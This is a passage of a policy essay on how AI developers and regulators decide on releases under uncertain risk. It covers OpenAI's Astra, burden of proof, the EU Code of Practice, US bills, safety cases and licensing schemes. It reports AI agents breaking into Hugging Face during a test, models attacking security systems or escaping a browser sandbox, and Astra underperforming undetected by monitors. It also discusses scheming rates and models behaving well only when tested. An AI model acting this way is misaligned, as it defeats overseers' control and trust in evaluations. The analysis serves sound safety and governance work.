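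Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 to the public. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, so this may not be a decision to withhold the model. Anthropic also uses Model 2 heavily for its own coding, data generation and other work. Many of the dangers in its misalignment assessment, such as a model tampering with safety research or with the training of its successors, come from this internal use. For those dangers, the important decision comes before any public release. Anthropic now reviews models before using them internally, and it first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls.

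### Astra

OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule this out for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from tests run over the previous few days. Without waiting for a firmer result, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

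By September 1, little uncertainty about the ability remained. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. It might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it.

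The announcement confirming that Astra had the dangerous ability also included the plan to release it. Both could appear together because the release decision depends on the chance of a disaster, which depends on the safeguards as well as the ability. Suppose that on August 7 the chance that Astra had the ability was between 0.2 and 1, and the chance of a disaster if it did was between 0.0005 and 0.01. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends puts the overall chance of a disaster between 0.0001 and 0.01. Confirming the ability raises the lower end to 0.0005 but leaves the upper end at 0.01, because the upper end was already calculated as if Astra certainly had the ability.

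With the utilities of the main example, a developer following Γ-maximin would withhold the model both before and after the confirmation, since limited release scores −4.06. If new safeguards then lowered the upper end to 0.004, limited release would score 1.976 and the developer would choose it. Suppose instead that a developer relied on best estimates, giving the ability a probability of 0.4 and a disaster a probability of 0.001 if the ability was real. It would first estimate the probability of disaster at 0.0004 and choose full release. Confirmation would raise that estimate to 0.001, and the developer would switch to limited release.

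OpenAI acted more like the first pattern. It became cautious before it had confirmed the ability, and moved towards release after strengthening the safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and planned to give access to the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders. It had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test.

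The case for release therefore depended on how good the safeguards were. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and other layers of protection might stop an attacker whom the model does not refuse, so this figure only roughly indicates how much those layers need to block.

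OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when it faced a very hard or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, since even after thirty tests without an attempt, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be almost 10%. It also depends on whether Astra behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. When OpenAI later released Astra, it disclosed that the model could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, which weakens both results.

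### Ratings without numbers

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rates risks with words such as "low". Neither phrase alone determines a decision. In the main example, someone might reasonably call both 0.0004 and 0.004 "very low", but full release has the highest expected utility at 0.0004, while limited release does at 0.004. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's ratings have no strict definition, and would be inclined to call the overall misalignment risk "medium". Without a definition, readers cannot tell whether the disagreement is about the danger or the word. The climate panel discussed earlier avoids this problem by giving each of its probability words a numerical meaning.

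Hill recommends reporting a wide range with a stated level of confidence. A developer could fairly object that a single number would suggest more precision than the developer has, but that objection does not apply to such a range.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on the benefit, which the February report discusses only briefly. Anthropic states that its development and deployment of AI pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as making safety practices workable for other developers and informing the public about AI. These may be valuable, but they come from Anthropic's overall position in the industry. If the company credits each new model with the full value of that position, it counts the same benefit many times, and nearly any release will seem worthwhile. The relevant benefit is how much worse off the world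 would be if Anthropic released a given model later or with tighter restrictions.

The companies that make these judgements also profit from release. They choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide when a result is good enough. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to be cautious about an obviously risky model that technically stays below a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made seemingly good release decisions. On this view, companies are not bound by their frameworks, though the frameworks indicate how they think.

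AI developers do not always act out of self-interest. Anthropic raised two of its own ratings in August and disclosed mistakes it could have kept to itself, and OpenAI delayed a model it could have sold. But the companies chose to publish these cases, and outsiders cannot know how many others there were.

Outside review could help, and Anthropic has allowed some. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report. METR did review that report's section on misalignment. Under the terms described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only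 from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not the observations behind it.

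## What regulators ask developers to show

When the evidence about a system's danger is inconclusive, the law can still determine what happens by assigning the *burden of proof*. Whoever has the burden must establish a claim, and loses if the evidence doesn't settle it. Suppose the law allows full release only if the probability of danger is below 0.001, roughly the point at which full release and withholding are equally good. A developer with the burden of proof can release the system only when the upper probability is below 0.001. If the government has the burden instead, it can block the release only when the lower probability is above 0.001.

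| Probability of danger | Developer must show safety | Government must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.0004 | release | release |
| 0.0001 to 0.004 | block | release |
| 0.002 to 0.01 | block | block |

The burden of proof matters only when the range includes the limit, as the range from 0.0001 to 0.004 does. In a choice between full release and withholding, putting the burden on the developer gives the same result as Γ-maximin, and putting it on the government gives the same result as Γ-maximax. Someone who relied on the best estimate of 0.0004 would allow the release whoever had the burden.

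A developer that cannot justify full release may still be able to justify limited release. Limited release is better than withholding the system if the probability of danger is below about 0.006, so a range that goes no higher than 0.004 is enough to justify it.

The burden of proof also determines how requiring more confidence affects release. Suppose evaluators are fairly confident that the probability is between 0.002 and 0.005, but highly confident only that it is between 0.0005 and 0.02. If the government has the burden, it can block the release when the law requires fair confidence but not when it requires high confidence, because the wider range includes probabilities below the 0.001 limit. Requiring stronger evidence for dangerous systems therefore makes release harder only if the developer has to provide that evidence.

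One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they know more about their systems. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually keep their data, model weights and training methods private. The burden also encourages them to test, as Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 did. If the law tolerates a small probability of danger, the burden need not block every system. The usual objection, that nobody can prove a system completely safe, applies only if the limit is zero.

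### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act has extra requirements for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary.

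In Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to specify acceptance criteria and determine "whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". They must then use that finding to decide whether to develop, sell or use the model. Under Measure 4.1, a developer normally defines measurable tiers for each risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The developer then applies these criteria with a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take further steps, such as adding safeguards or restricting access, and assess the risks again.

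The developer therefore has the burden of proof, but it also writes the criteria and first judges whether it has met them. A developer that chose a lenient tier could easily pass its own test, so a regulator has to examine the criteria as well as the results.

The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may not have drawn out its full abilities, and attackers may get around its safeguards. The specific factors that developers must consider concern uncertainty, and the Code does not explicitly require a larger margin for a more severe harm. A regulator could still argue that an appropriate margin is larger for a pandemic than for a financial loss.

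Severity can affect the decision through the limit rather than the margin. Under expected utility, the limit falls when the possible loss grows and the benefit does not, so the developer could keep the same margin.

Adding a margin to a best estimate can have the same effect as using the upper probability. With a limit of 0.001 and a tenfold margin, the developer needs a best estimate below 0.0001. In the main example, the best estimate is 0.0004. Ten times that is 0.004, which is also the upper probability, so both methods rule out full release, though they can give different results for other systems.

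| Best estimate | Upper probability | Ten times the best estimate | Passes with a margin of ten | Passes on upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | no | no |
| 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | no | yes |
| 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | yes | no |

A fixed margin is too strict when the evidence is good and too lenient when it is poor. The Code's margin should avoid both errors because it has to reflect the uncertainty in each case. If the developer set the margin by dividing the upper probability by the best estimate, the two methods would always agree.

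This comparison is harder for tiers that describe abilities. A developer might set the dangerous tier at a score of 60% on a hacking test and add safeguards when a model reaches 45%. The 15-point margin allows for some error in the test, but it doesn't correspond to any particular probability of disaster.

### American proposals in late 2026

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law of this kind, but it had a voluntary review of new models before release under Executive Order 14409. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the government's standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

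*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Its table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Main rule | Who checks the model | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
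| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval before release | Independent organisations | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Model must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Independent organisations | Under discussion in Congress |
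| Anthropic's draft | Government must convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Anthropic has promised revisions |

The MONITOR Act most clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a model cannot go on the market without approval. How much protection this offers depends on what the developer has to show. A regulator that approved any model with a probability of danger below 0.01 would approve full release across the whole range in the main example.

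The SAFE AI Act would also require developers to satisfy the government. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wants companies to be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would test models before internal use and before release.

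Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government would rely mainly on an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The burden of proof under that power would probably fall on the government, so an inconclusive range of risk estimates would permit release during that time but could block it afterwards. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

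The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability would give developers a reason to treat other people's losses as their own, whatever the regulator decides. It works less well for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The same test would apply whether a model threatened 51 lives or a billion. The reported wording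 gives no minimum probability, so a court would have to decide whether a chance somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in 250 was enough.

The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft would require the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might still weigh that harm against the benefit of release.

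The evidence may also be unreliable, because evaluators could certify themselves and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If an honest evaluator could only estimate the risk within a wide range, the government still would not have enough evidence to win its case.

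There is a good argument for some court review, because officials with the power to block models could use it against companies they dislike. Hashim thinks this fear explains much of Anthropic's draft. But a court can check for abuse without making the government prove that a model is dangerous. It could ask whether officials applied the published standard fairly, and still require the developer to show that its model met it.

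### Safety cases

If developers have the burden of proof, they need a way to present their evidence. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Buhl and colleagues that developers use safety cases to show that they meet a regulator's standards. A developer might claim that a model is safe enough for selected companies to use under monitoring, and the safety case has to include the assumptions that connect the evidence to that claim. That safety case would not justify publishing the model's weights, because monitoring would no longer be possible.

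A well-organised safety case can still leave out uncertainty. In a hypothetical case from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. The 5% would be enough for a simple safety case. But if the developer saw scheming in 5 of 100 independent tests, the 95% upper bound is slightly above 10%, so a developer with the burden of proof would narrowly fail at that level of confidence. If it saw scheming in 50 of 1,000 tests, the bound would be about 6.3% and it would pass.

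That calculation assumes that the model schemes equally often in tests and in real use. If the evidence allows the rate to be five percentage points higher in real use, the upper bound after 1,000 tests is about 11.3%, and the developer fails again. To pass, it would need evidence that the two rates are closer, or a model that schemes less.

If the safety case must state this assumption separately from the bound, a developer cannot meet the burden of proof just by leaving the less certain part out of the calculation.

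### Licences that unsafe developers would not want

Singh and colleagues ask when a regulator could design a market that developers with unacceptable systems would choose not to enter. In their scheme, a developer pays an entry fee *C* and chooses a licence. The licence caps the developer's earnings at an amount that depends on how its system does in tests and is never more than *R*. The regulator offers only licences under which a developer with a non-compliant system can expect to earn at most *C*. A developer with a compliant system must be able to expect more than *C* from at least one of these licences.

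For example, suppose the fee is 15 and the licence lets a developer earn 250 if its system passes a test and nothing if it fails. The developer breaks even if the chance of passing is

15/250 = 6%.

If a non-compliant system has a 5% chance of passing, its developer can expect to earn 12.5 and has no reason to pay 15 to enter. If a compliant system has an 80% chance, its developer can expect to earn 200. A developer's decision to enter is therefore evidence that its system complies, as long as the developer knows the system's chances of passing.

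Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist exactly when the non-compliant patterns of test results form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. The distributions here describe how often different systems would produce each result, not how uncertain someone is about danger.

To see why mixtures matter, suppose a rule forbids a service if at least 1% of its test answers help with hacking, or if at least 1% help with making weapons.

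| Service | Answers that help with hacking | Answers that help with weapons | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 1.6% | 0% | forbidden |
| Model H | 0% | 1.6% | forbidden |
| Half of requests to each model | 0.8% | 0.8% | allowed |

A developer with two forbidden models, G and H, can comply by sending each request to one of them at random, although 1.6% of answers are still harmful. The regulator cannot fix this by adjusting the licences. Under any licence, the mixed service's expected earnings are the average of G's and H's. If neither G nor H can expect to recover the fee, the mixture can't either, but neither can a single model that gives 0.8% of each kind of harmful answer, which the rule allows.

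The regulator could instead forbid any service whose harmful answers of both kinds total 1% or more. This would close the loophole, but it would also exclude a model with 0.6% of each kind, which met the original limits. The same loophole can arise whenever a developer must pass every item on a checklist, because mixing systems that fail different items may produce one that passes them all.

The licence can also change in value as test results arrive. It starts at the fee, and each result multiplies its value by

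1 + λ(*h* − τ),

where *h* is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, τ is the required share of harmless answers, and the developer chooses λ, which sets how much it bets on the next answer. If τ is 0.99 and λ is 0.5, a harmless answer raises the value by 0.5% and a harmful one cuts it by 49.5%. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, these changes cancel out on average. A model that gave only harmless answers would raise the licence from 15 to its maximum of 250 after 565 of them.

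Singh and colleagues tried a related method on two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water. The non-compliant classifier often relied on the background, while the compliant one relied on it less. The compliant classifier's licence reached the maximum of 250, and the other classifier never recovered its fee of 15. But the regulator had used the non-compliant classifier to define the forbidden results. A regulator facing a new kind of AI system would not have as clear an example of what to forbid.

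The scheme relies on developers responding rationally to expected earnings and knowing how their systems will do in the tests. A developer that puts its chance of passing between 3% and 50% has expected earnings between 7.5 and 125, before paying a fee of 15. Under Γ-maximin it compares the fee with the lowest figure and stays out, while under Γ-maximax it compares the fee with the highest and enters. An optimistic developer with a non-compliant system may therefore enter even though the licences would deter it if it knew its true chance of passing.

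The regulator must also be able to limit what the developer gains. A company that can use a model internally, or attract investors by releasing it, may enter even if it expects to lose money on the licence. Compliance depends only on test results, so a dangerous system that behaves well whenever it detects a test counts as compliant, and its developer has an incentive to enter.
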